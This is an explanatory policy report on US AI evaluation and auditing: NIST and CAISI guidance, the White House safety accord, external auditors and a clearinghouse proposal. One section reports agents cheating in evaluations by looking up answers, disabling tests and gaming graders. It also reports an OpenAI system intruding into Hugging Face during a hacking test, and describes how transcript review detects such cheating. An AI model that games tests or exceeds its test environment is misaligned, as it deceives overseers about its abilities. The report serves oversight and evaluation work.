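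The framework's secrecy is the hardest to justify. The framework is supposed to contain rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and partners' access, which would be unlikely to help anyone break into a network. If it also describes security measures at the testing sites, officials could redact those passages. The White House official's only explanation was that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

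### The case against it

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours large companies, since open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Nvidia, which supports open models, attended the August meetings, but a start-up that wasn't invited can't plan its security or release schedule around rules it hasn't read.

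Secrecy also makes informed criticism difficult. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* had to rely on leaks for its judgement that the framework doesn't seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety. Neither supporters nor critics can check that judgement without seeing the framework itself.

The restrictions may also have spread to CAISI. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story. In a letter then published by his office, Republican Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and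 that CAISI had warned American businesses about insecure software in its reports on DeepSeek.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, so any pause on Chinese models was short. The lack of reports on American models is harder to interpret, because CAISI last published a full one in 2024, long before the order.

The 2024 report on o1 suggests how much a government can disclose. In it, US AISI and UK AISI named the model, described the test conditions, called their findings preliminary and acknowledged that the early version's trouble with tools might have lowered its scores. An outsider can use such a report to check a company's claim about its own product, but can't do this with a classified NSA designation, even if the test behind it is better.

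### A public tier of evaluations

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) proposes keeping the classified benchmark and adding a public tier of CAISI evaluations. Taylor helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. He would start with biodefence, child safety and ways of tracing synthetic material, because NIST's consortium already has groups working on them. He says the results should show what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much is still unmeasured.

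Federal purchasing would give companies a reason to take part. An agency could require a supplier to show which constraints were checked, how, and with what uncertainty. Taylor suggests trying this in a few programmes first, citing NIST's long-running validation of cryptographic modules as a precedent. CAISI already has a procurement agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, so it would have a natural partner for a trial. Auditors and advocacy groups would benefit only if the agencies published the evidence instead of leaving it in contract files.

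Taylor answers the objection that publishing a test shows adversaries what to evade by arguing that cryptography settled the matter decades ago, since the algorithms that protect federal systems are public. The comparison works for test methods but not for test questions. A public encryption algorithm stays secure because its users' keys are secret and can't be learned by studying the algorithm, whereas a benchmark question loses its value once a model has trained on the answer. A public tier would therefore need to publish its methods and results but hide at least some questions, much like NIST's face recognition tests.

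Biodefence is also an awkward place to start because Britain withheld its biology findings. CAISI could publish scores and describe the kinds of task without releasing the questions, as it did for part of its work on Chinese models.

Taylor also proposes placing government evaluators inside or alongside the companies' own teams. He compares present testing to inspecting a computer chip only at the end of the production line, when it is too late to learn which step went wrong. He cites an OpenAI system that got into the infrastructure of the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked the incident to its own tests.

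Evaluators on site might have noticed sooner, but they might also come to see things as their hosts do. Taylor makes a similar complaint about a rival plan for an industry-funded standards body. He relies on published methods and reproducible measurements to keep the evaluators independent. This would work for tests that outsiders can rerun, but few could repeat a test on an unreleased model.

### Bills to make testing compulsory

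Taylor's plan would apply only to companies that sell to the government. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require tests of some models before release, and named two proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft in July, would create frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models.

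H.R. 6356 would be the more useful of the two to a civil rights group, since neither the NSA's benchmark nor CAISI's list of duties covers discrimination. In either case, a mandatory test would inform the public only if the law also required someone to publish the result.

Federal pre-release testing was still voluntary in early December 2026. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law by then.

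## Federal guidance on how to run and read an evaluation

Outsiders may never see the results of the NSA's benchmark, but they can use the methods that NIST publishes. An auditor can follow NIST's guidance when testing a product, and an advocacy group can use it to question a vendor's figures. The guidance is free and voluntary. Five documents from 2026 cover much of the work of evaluating an AI system:

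| Document | Subject | First published |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmarks and reporting the results | January (draft) |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical models for benchmark results | February |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring systems in use | March |
| AI 200-2, the TEVV-Athlon framework | Designing an assessment for a particular purpose | August (draft) |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring how far AI raises people's abilities | November (draft) |

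### Running a benchmark

AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, in which software marks the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft reflects CAISI's experience of testing models with American AI companies. Its main readers are technical staff at developers, at organisations that deploy AI and at third-party evaluators. Its three parts cover, in order, deciding what to measure and picking a suitable benchmark, running the test and looking for faults, and analysing and reporting the results.

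Much of the advice concerns trade-offs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, mentions four design principles in the draft: comparability between models, similarity to real use, cost control, and getting the best performance out of each model. These principles can conflict. For example, giving every model the same prompt simplifies comparison, but a prompt that suits one model may reduce another's performance.

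The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each task as well as totals, which can show whether one model is really better. Suppose model A solves 165 of 300 tasks and model B solves 150. From the totals alone, the 5-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, so it could be chance. If the task results show that A solved everything B did plus 15 more, the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points and A is clearly ahead on this kind of task. If A solved 45 tasks that B didn't and B solved 30 that A didn't, the margin is nearly 6 points and the gap could still be chance.

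### Accuracy on the test and accuracy on similar questions

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3) distinguishes two things that a score can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. A hospital that tests a model on 40 questions about drug interactions usually wants to know its generalized accuracy, because the hospital's doctors will ask other questions.

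The usual margin of error applies to generalized accuracy. If a model attempts each of *n* tasks once and solves a proportion *p*, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At a pass rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points on 40 tasks and about 6 on 300. A score of 50% on 40 tasks is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 65%. Halving the margin requires four times as many tasks.

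The uncertainty has two sources. A model may succeed on some attempts at a question and fail on others, and the benchmark may happen to contain unusually easy or hard questions. Only the first affects benchmark accuracy. If *k* is the number of attempts at each question, *W* the average variance between attempts at the same question, and *B* the variance between questions, the squared standard errors are roughly

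benchmark accuracy: *W* / (*nk*)

generalized accuracy: (*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n*

Consider three hypothetical models that all average 50% on the same 40 tasks:

| Model's chance of solving a task | Attempts per task | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 1 | 0 points | 15 points |
| | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| 90% on half, 10% on the rest | 1 | 9 | 15 |
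| | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 50% on every task | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Repeating the same tasks greatly improves the estimate of generalized accuracy for a model whose results vary between attempts, but not for one that gets the same result on a task every time. An evaluator with money for 400 runs therefore needs to know how consistent the model is before choosing between more tasks and more attempts at each. NIST found both patterns in real data. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy questions, the models' results on the table questions varied less between attempts at the same question but more from one question to the next.

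NIST prefers the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together, much like the item response theory behind CAISI's ratings. In a trial with 22 models and three benchmarks, it produced scores similar to those from simple averaging, often with narrower confidence intervals. But it relies on more assumptions than averaging does, so an auditor who receives such an interval should ask which assumptions were made and whether anyone checked them.

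The method can expose problems with the test questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A vendor's claim that its product passed the "hard" questions may therefore be weak evidence of the product's ability.

None of these margins accounts for a badly chosen benchmark or for how consistently a model performs on any one task. For example, one agent might always solve the same 70% of tasks, while another has a 70% chance of solving each task. Over five runs, the first solves 70% of the tasks every time, but the second does so for only 17% of them (0.7⁵). Their average scores are the same, but a customer can plan around the first agent's failures because they always occur on the same tasks.

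Princeton University researchers ran 14 leading models five times on each task and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy had risen steadily. They asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

### How often agents cheat

A narrow confidence interval doesn't help if the agent obtained its answers improperly. CAISI searched the records of its past agent tests for cheating, which NIST defines as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built the task. An agent can cheat in this sense without intending to deceive anyone. Cheating includes "solution contamination", where the agent finds the answer in a source such as the internet, and "grader gaming", where it satisfies the automatic marking without doing the task.

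| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Looked up published solutions | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's private version (hacking) | Crashed the target without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

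These are minimum figures, because CAISI's search may have missed cases. Failed attempts were much more common. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* reports that all 14 models in one analysis tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded.

CAISI gave each transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote and did, to several AI reviewers to find cases of cheating. The reviewers also received the intended solution and examples of known tricks, according to NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every successful case.

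The effect of cheating on scores varies by benchmark. OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 SWE-bench tasks with code written to satisfy the tests, so marking those as failures would lower its score by 1 percentage point. CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in at least three of them. A model that always used those three loopholes would gain up to 20 percentage points over one that never did, which could reverse a ranking. The overall cheating rate of 4.8% does not show how large this difference could be.

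CAISI changed its tests as a result. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. It also rewrote unclear rules. For example, the CVE-Bench instructions now include the previously missing requirement that agents use the specified flaw, and state that any other route counts as a failure. NIST cites a case in which closing off sources of answers cut performance by about 15%.

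How an evaluator counts cheating can largely determine a test's result. In June 2026 METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. According to R&D World, the estimated horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, which is its usual rule, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded the affected runs. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

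Evaluators need to read the transcripts, not just ask the model whether it cheated. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested on hacking tasks sometimes tried to cheat, and models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This rate counts attempts, so it can't be compared with CAISI's figures for successful cheating.

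Anyone reading an agent score should therefore ask who reviewed the transcripts and how runs with cheating were handled. Published transcripts let outsiders check for themselves. The SWE-bench project posts the logs behind its leaderboard, so when users discovered a loophole in the benchmark, they could assess how much it had affected past results. For secret tests, CAISI recommends sharing transcripts from a representative subset of the tasks.

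### Watching a system after release

Tests before release can't show how a system behaves once thousands of people depend on it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, the document NIST numbers AI 800-4, divide monitoring into six kinds:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended;
- operations: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure;
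- human factors: whether people get clear, high-quality results;
- security: whether it resists attack and misuse;
- compliance: whether it follows the relevant rules;
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes "human flourishing".

The document contains few instructions and mainly lists what practitioners don't know how to do. It draws on three workshops CAISI held in 2025 and its review of 87 papers. Workshop participants complained that they had no trusted standards, that it was often unclear what to monitor, and that companies shared too little about incidents. Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the literature, and Rao and colleagues think this may mean researchers have neglected them.

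An auditor can still use the six categories to find gaps in a client's monitoring plan. A company that tracks only server failures and security alerts, for example, won't notice that its benefits chatbot confuses elderly applicants. But the document doesn't set a minimum frequency for checks or an error rate that should trigger action, so an auditor can't certify anybody against it.

NIST has continued the work on incidents with a workshop in May 2026 that more than 400 people attended, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The agency plans to update its guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents, and it listed sharing information about incidents as future work. NHTSA already compels companies to share information about vehicle crashes.

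### Designing an assessment with TEVV-Athlon

TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. A chatbot can pass verification but fail validation if its specification was poor.

The TEVV-Athlon draft describes how an organisation can build an assessment around its own objectives. Corporate Compliance Insights names the four stages, which a county could apply to a chatbot that helps people claim food aid roughly as follows:

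1. **Articulate and organize.** The county states its objective, say, that eligible people should complete a correct claim.
2. **Define and construct.** It decides what to measure, such as wrong advice about eligibility and the number of people who give up, and builds the tests.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the tests and collects the data.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It combines the results and asks whether they really answer the original question.

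The draft calls the tests "events" and "tools", and they produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts being measured. NIST intends the method to work for anything from a simple statistical model to an AI agent.

This flexibility helps a county with an unusual product, but it makes results harder to compare, because two organisations can follow the same four stages and measure different things. It also gives the organisation control over the first stage. If the county never asks whether the chatbot gives worse advice in Spanish, careful work in the other three stages won't reveal the problem. An auditor should start by checking what is missing from the list of objectives. Corporate Compliance Insights makes the related point that nobody should aim to show a system has "passed TEVV".

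### Measuring how much AI helps people

A benchmark measures what a model can do alone. It can't show whether a novice with the model would do better than a novice without it, because the user may ask the wrong questions or fail to follow the answers. Uplift studies are meant to measure that difference. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) describes them as testing whether AI meaningfully improves people's ability to carry out tasks, compared with a status quo such as searching the internet.

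NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, on 24 November. Comments are open until 22 February 2027. These studies matter to both critics and promoters of AI because they can test whether a model helps amateurs with dangerous biology or whether a tutoring program helps children with fractions.

Uplift studies need many participants. Suppose 100 volunteers use a model and 100 use only a search engine, and 30% of the first group and 20% of the second complete a task. The measured uplift is 10 percentage points, but its 95% margin of error is about 12 points, so the true uplift may be zero. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 570 people in each group. The uplift also depends on the comparison, so a company that compares its AI tutor with no help will report a larger uplift than one that compares it with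 a good textbook.

### Who shapes the guidance

Anyone can comment on the drafts. On 31 March 2026, 18 organisations led by the National Fair Housing Alliance responded to AI 800-2 in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). They praised the attempt to make evaluations more rigorous but said the draft gave too little guidance on testing for discrimination. The organisations wanted evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and employment to check whether a model treats protected groups differently, and to publish separate results for each group. They also asked NIST to support new benchmarks for these fields.

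Outsiders can't easily tell what became of such requests. NIST said that CAISI did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, although they may be subject to disclosure. It said only that it may release the comments on TEVV-Athlon. Yet in *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), NIST told contributors that their submissions would become part of the public record. Publishing comments on every draft would let readers see whether NIST had followed a developer's advice over a civil rights group's, or ignored both.

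A second way to contribute to the guidance is to join the NIST AI Consortium, which has roughly 280 member organisations. Members must sign an agreement, whereas anyone with an email address can comment on a draft. Membership can bring earlier access. The largest of the three workshops behind AI 800-4 was held for the consortium, ten months before publication. Rao and colleagues counted about 200 outside experts from "academia and industry" across the three workshops and did not mention advocacy groups separately. They quoted participants anonymously, so readers can't tell which concerns came from companies that sell monitoring tools.

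Civil society had some part in AI 800-4. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, and Jacob Pratt of the non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed drafts, though the acknowledgements don't show what they changed. CAISI has given no public sign so far that it has accepted the NFHA group's main requests for AI 800-2. The White House's order to remove references to diversity from the AI Risk Management Framework probably makes that harder, though testing for unlawful discrimination would not conflict with the order.

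Some of this work may eventually carry more weight than guidance. NIST planned to submit its 2025 proposal for a testing standard to INCITS/AI, the industry-led committee that represents the United States in international AI standards. If the international standards body takes up the proposal, NIST will have no more influence than a typical contributor. Advocacy groups that want to shape the final text would then have to follow it through committees to which companies can afford to send staff for years.

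### Who has used it

NFHA offers the best evidence that civil society can use the guidance. It applied the draft of AI 800-2 in testing whether several language models would steer homebuyers by race when recommending houses. The exercise showed that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, in defining what to measure. By reading the raw data, staff found invented answers and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed. NFHA also worried that the test would break if a company withdrew the AI model used as a judge.

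The International Network, whose ten members include the United States, based its July 2026 guide for third-party evaluators on AI 800-2. The guide adds practical advice, such as checking automated marking against human judgement on a sample of answers. It excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, which is what NFHA was measuring.

According to NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI also contributed what it had learned about cheating to a joint paper with the British institute and other evaluators. That paper is evidently *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), which comes with ready-made programs for detecting refusals and other behaviour. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) followed a seven-step guide from the British institute to build a tool that checks whether a model's stated reasoning matches its answer.

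These examples come from an advocacy group, governments and researchers. There is little evidence that commercial auditors follow the documents in paid work, perhaps because they seldom publish their reports. It is also unclear how much standards help once people adopt them. A 2026 report for NIST only outlines a possible way to find out whether AI standards meet their goals.

### Does free guidance mainly help large firms?

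A small organisation may reasonably object that it lacks the money and staff to follow NIST's guidance. Running 300 tasks five times each takes 1,500 runs, which would cost $75 at 5 cents for a short question and answer. At $85 a run, AISI's figure for one long hacking run with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the total would be about $127,500, excluding the cost of reading transcripts. Rao and colleagues list computing costs and the shortage of qualified staff among the barriers to monitoring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science acknowledges that third-party evaluators often have few resources, but leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

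Guidance can't give evaluators access either. METR could study GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning only because OpenAI supplied it, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. An evaluator without such an arrangement can follow every recommendation in AI 800-2 and still see only what an ordinary customer sees.

The objection is strongest for tests of advanced agents and for uplift studies. It is much weaker for simple question-and-answer tests, which NFHA's experience suggests a non-profit can run, and weaker still for reading other people's results. Anyone who knows a score and the number of tasks can work out the margin of error with a calculator. Large firms already employ statisticians, so they may learn less from AI 800-3 than a city's purchasing office does. That office could ask bidders for the number of tasks and attempts, the result for each task,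 and the score with cheating counted as failure. If a vendor refuses, the office can give the contract to someone else.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) noted that evaluation results increasingly inform insurance underwriting, regulatory compliance and third-party credentialing. It asked NIST to acknowledge non-technical readers. A two-page guide to reading a benchmark report would serve these readers better than another technical draft. CAISI could also release complete transcripts from tests it no longer uses. A small auditor could then practise finding cheating in the transcripts and compare its review with CAISI's, without paying to run any tests.

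## Outside auditors under the White House accord and in the clearinghouse proposal

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The companies promised to have outsiders check their safety controls, but no federal body does the checking. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

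### Four layers of control and the first deadlines

The accord's text, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
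2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal and external auditors.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence. The resulting deadlines appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

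| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the board committee to check whether the company has kept the accord | 31 January 2027 |

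The companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to apply, which is awkward. They also write those standards themselves. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a board committee could review compliance in January without any audit findings.

The wording changed too. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the December statement as saying the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The omission of "independent" may be shorthand, but monitoring a model is a different job from testing a company's controls. A contractor could test a chatbot every month without checking whether the company acts on the results.

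*Axios* summed up the terms as "police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Companies that lie about an audit face some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. But a company could still commission a weak audit and describe it accurately. The signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

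### Who counts as an auditor

The accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules, but her examples are sound. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is examining, or might agree to leave the most serious risks out of the audit. Customers could then mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for approval of the whole system.

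Expertise is a separate difficulty. Desai argues that an AI audit needs both an accounting firm's skill in checking whether a company follows its own procedures and a technical evaluator's knowledge of how a model might cheat on a test. She points to a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and the AI Underwriting Company, which combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents every quarter.

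The choice of auditor is also becoming political. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk. Without published criteria for choosing auditors, a company could reject a demanding evaluator because of the evaluator's politics, or a government could press it to do so, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether competence played any part in the decision.

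### What the first evaluators may see and publish

Two signatories had brought in outsiders before the December meeting. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR's first results show both the value and the limits of such access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator with only public information would have had little basis for that disagreement.

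Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

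OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

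Another, more restrictive condition prevents Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could keep the account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

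Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He finds plausible OpenAI's claim that the four agreements satisfy the White House accord, but argues that they fall short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as an employee. If he is right on both points, the accord requires less than OpenAI, one of its signatories, had already offered.

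### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for describing how much confidence an audit deserves. It has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- AAL-1 is the best practice that existed in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular system.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company.
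- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take progressively less on trust. At AAL-4 the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

If a company claims that it tests every new model for hacking ability before its own staff may use it, an auditor at AAL-1 might read the company's test reports and try a few tests on one model. At AAL-2, the auditor might also examine training records, interview staff and look for models that the company never tested. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be sure that the company hadn't forged the records or hidden a model.

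Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2. The accord does not specify a level. The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo and AVERI, which would get more work if companies followed its advice. The scale is still useful whoever does the auditing, because customers learn very little when a company says it was "independently audited" without giving a level.

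An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. The paper therefore recommends that auditors state the assumptions their findings depend on, and that the findings lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, a report on a model would expire once its developer retrained the model.

### When a company picks and pays its auditor

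An auditor that depends on a company for its income has a reason to avoid reporting bad news about it. If a contract is worth $2 million a year and usually lasts ten years, an unwelcome finding puts up to $20 million at risk. The auditor may soften its language or accept a narrower scope without writing anything false.

The company's power to choose can distort results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a system has a serious fault that any given auditor has an 80% chance of finding. A single auditor assigned at random would miss it 20% of the time. If the company could see draft findings from three auditors and keep the most favourable one, the chance that at least one had missed the fault would be

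1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

The calculation assumes that the auditors' mistakes are independent. Several auditors would probably miss the same subtle fault, so the real effect would be smaller. But the company would still get a clean report more often than it deserved.

Anthropic lists independence among its requirements for evaluators and says they should not hold equity in the company. Yet Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits when customers trust models like Anthropic's. These interests don't make its findings wrong, and a large consulting firm can survive losing one client more easily than a small evaluator can. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has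 settled how to fund independent evaluation, what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

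### The clearinghouse, step by step

A memo published the day before the accord would take both the choice and the payment out of the company's hands. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a new federal body that would work as follows:

1. **Oversight.** The government creates the clearinghouse and gives it direct oversight of firms that audit AI.
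2. **Accreditation.** The clearinghouse recognises auditors that meet clear minimum standards.
3. **Funding.** AI companies that opt in pay a fee, which finances the auditors and helps new firms enter the market.
4. **Assignment.** The clearinghouse, not the company, decides which accredited auditor examines which company.

Assigning auditors to companies is the most important step. A company can't then choose the most lenient of three auditors, and an auditor that reports a serious fault doesn't have to fear that the company will replace it. The fee also helps, because it means an auditor's income doesn't depend on any one company's goodwill.

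American financial auditing doesn't go this far, because each listed company still selects and pays its own auditor. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals, registers and inspects those auditors. In an earlier report, NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the Department of Commerce, drew on public comments to suggest similar boards for AI auditing. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke accreditation.

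Accreditation will be hard to do well. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. A clearinghouse could check that an auditor has skilled staff, secure computers and no financial stake in its clients. It would have more trouble deciding whether the auditor's test for deception in a model works, because experts disagree about that. Strict requirements would also leave few firms to choose from. NTIA found that demand for qualified people far exceeded supply.

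The weakest part of the clearinghouse proposal is the opt-in fee. If six companies each paid $20 million a year, the clearinghouse would have $120 million. A company that expected a bad audit could avoid both the audit and the fee by leaving, which would cut the budget by a sixth. Even the threat of leaving would give it some influence over the clearinghouse. The PCAOB avoids this problem because its fee is compulsory. A voluntary clearinghouse would need to offer companies something in return, such as eligibility for federal contracts or cheaper insurance.

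### Have court rulings weakened agency independence?

The Federation of American Scientists defends the design partly by citing two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*. It argues that these decisions constrain the independence and expertise of federal agencies, which will erode neutral technical oversight by government. It therefore wants Congress to have agencies oversee private auditors instead.

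Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. If a regulator tried to use an old law to make AI audits compulsory, a court would decide for itself whether the law allowed that. The ruling does not affect whether the president can pressure an agency. Nor does it require judges to second-guess a laboratory's measurements, since courts still give weight to an agency's findings of fact.

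*Slaughter*, a case about independence, arose when President Trump dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission whom Congress had protected from dismissal without cause. A commissioner who can be dismissed at any time has a reason to avoid findings that embarrass the White House, so the memo's claim is fair for commissions of that kind.

The argument is less convincing for the bodies that test AI today. NIST and NHTSA belong to cabinet departments, and their heads never had this protection. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, and neither departure depended on a new legal doctrine. Political control was already a problem for these bodies, and the rulings did little to change that.

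The argument also weakens the memo's own proposal. If the president can dismiss the head of a federal clearinghouse, he can influence which auditors it accredits, and the dispute over evaluators' ties to effective altruism suggests what that pressure might look like. Moving the work to a private body wouldn't fully solve this. The PCAOB is legally a non-profit corporation, yet in 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had protected its members too strongly from dismissal. A simpler safeguard would be to use a lottery with published rules to assign auditors who have no conflict of interest, so that anyone could see if an official had interfered.

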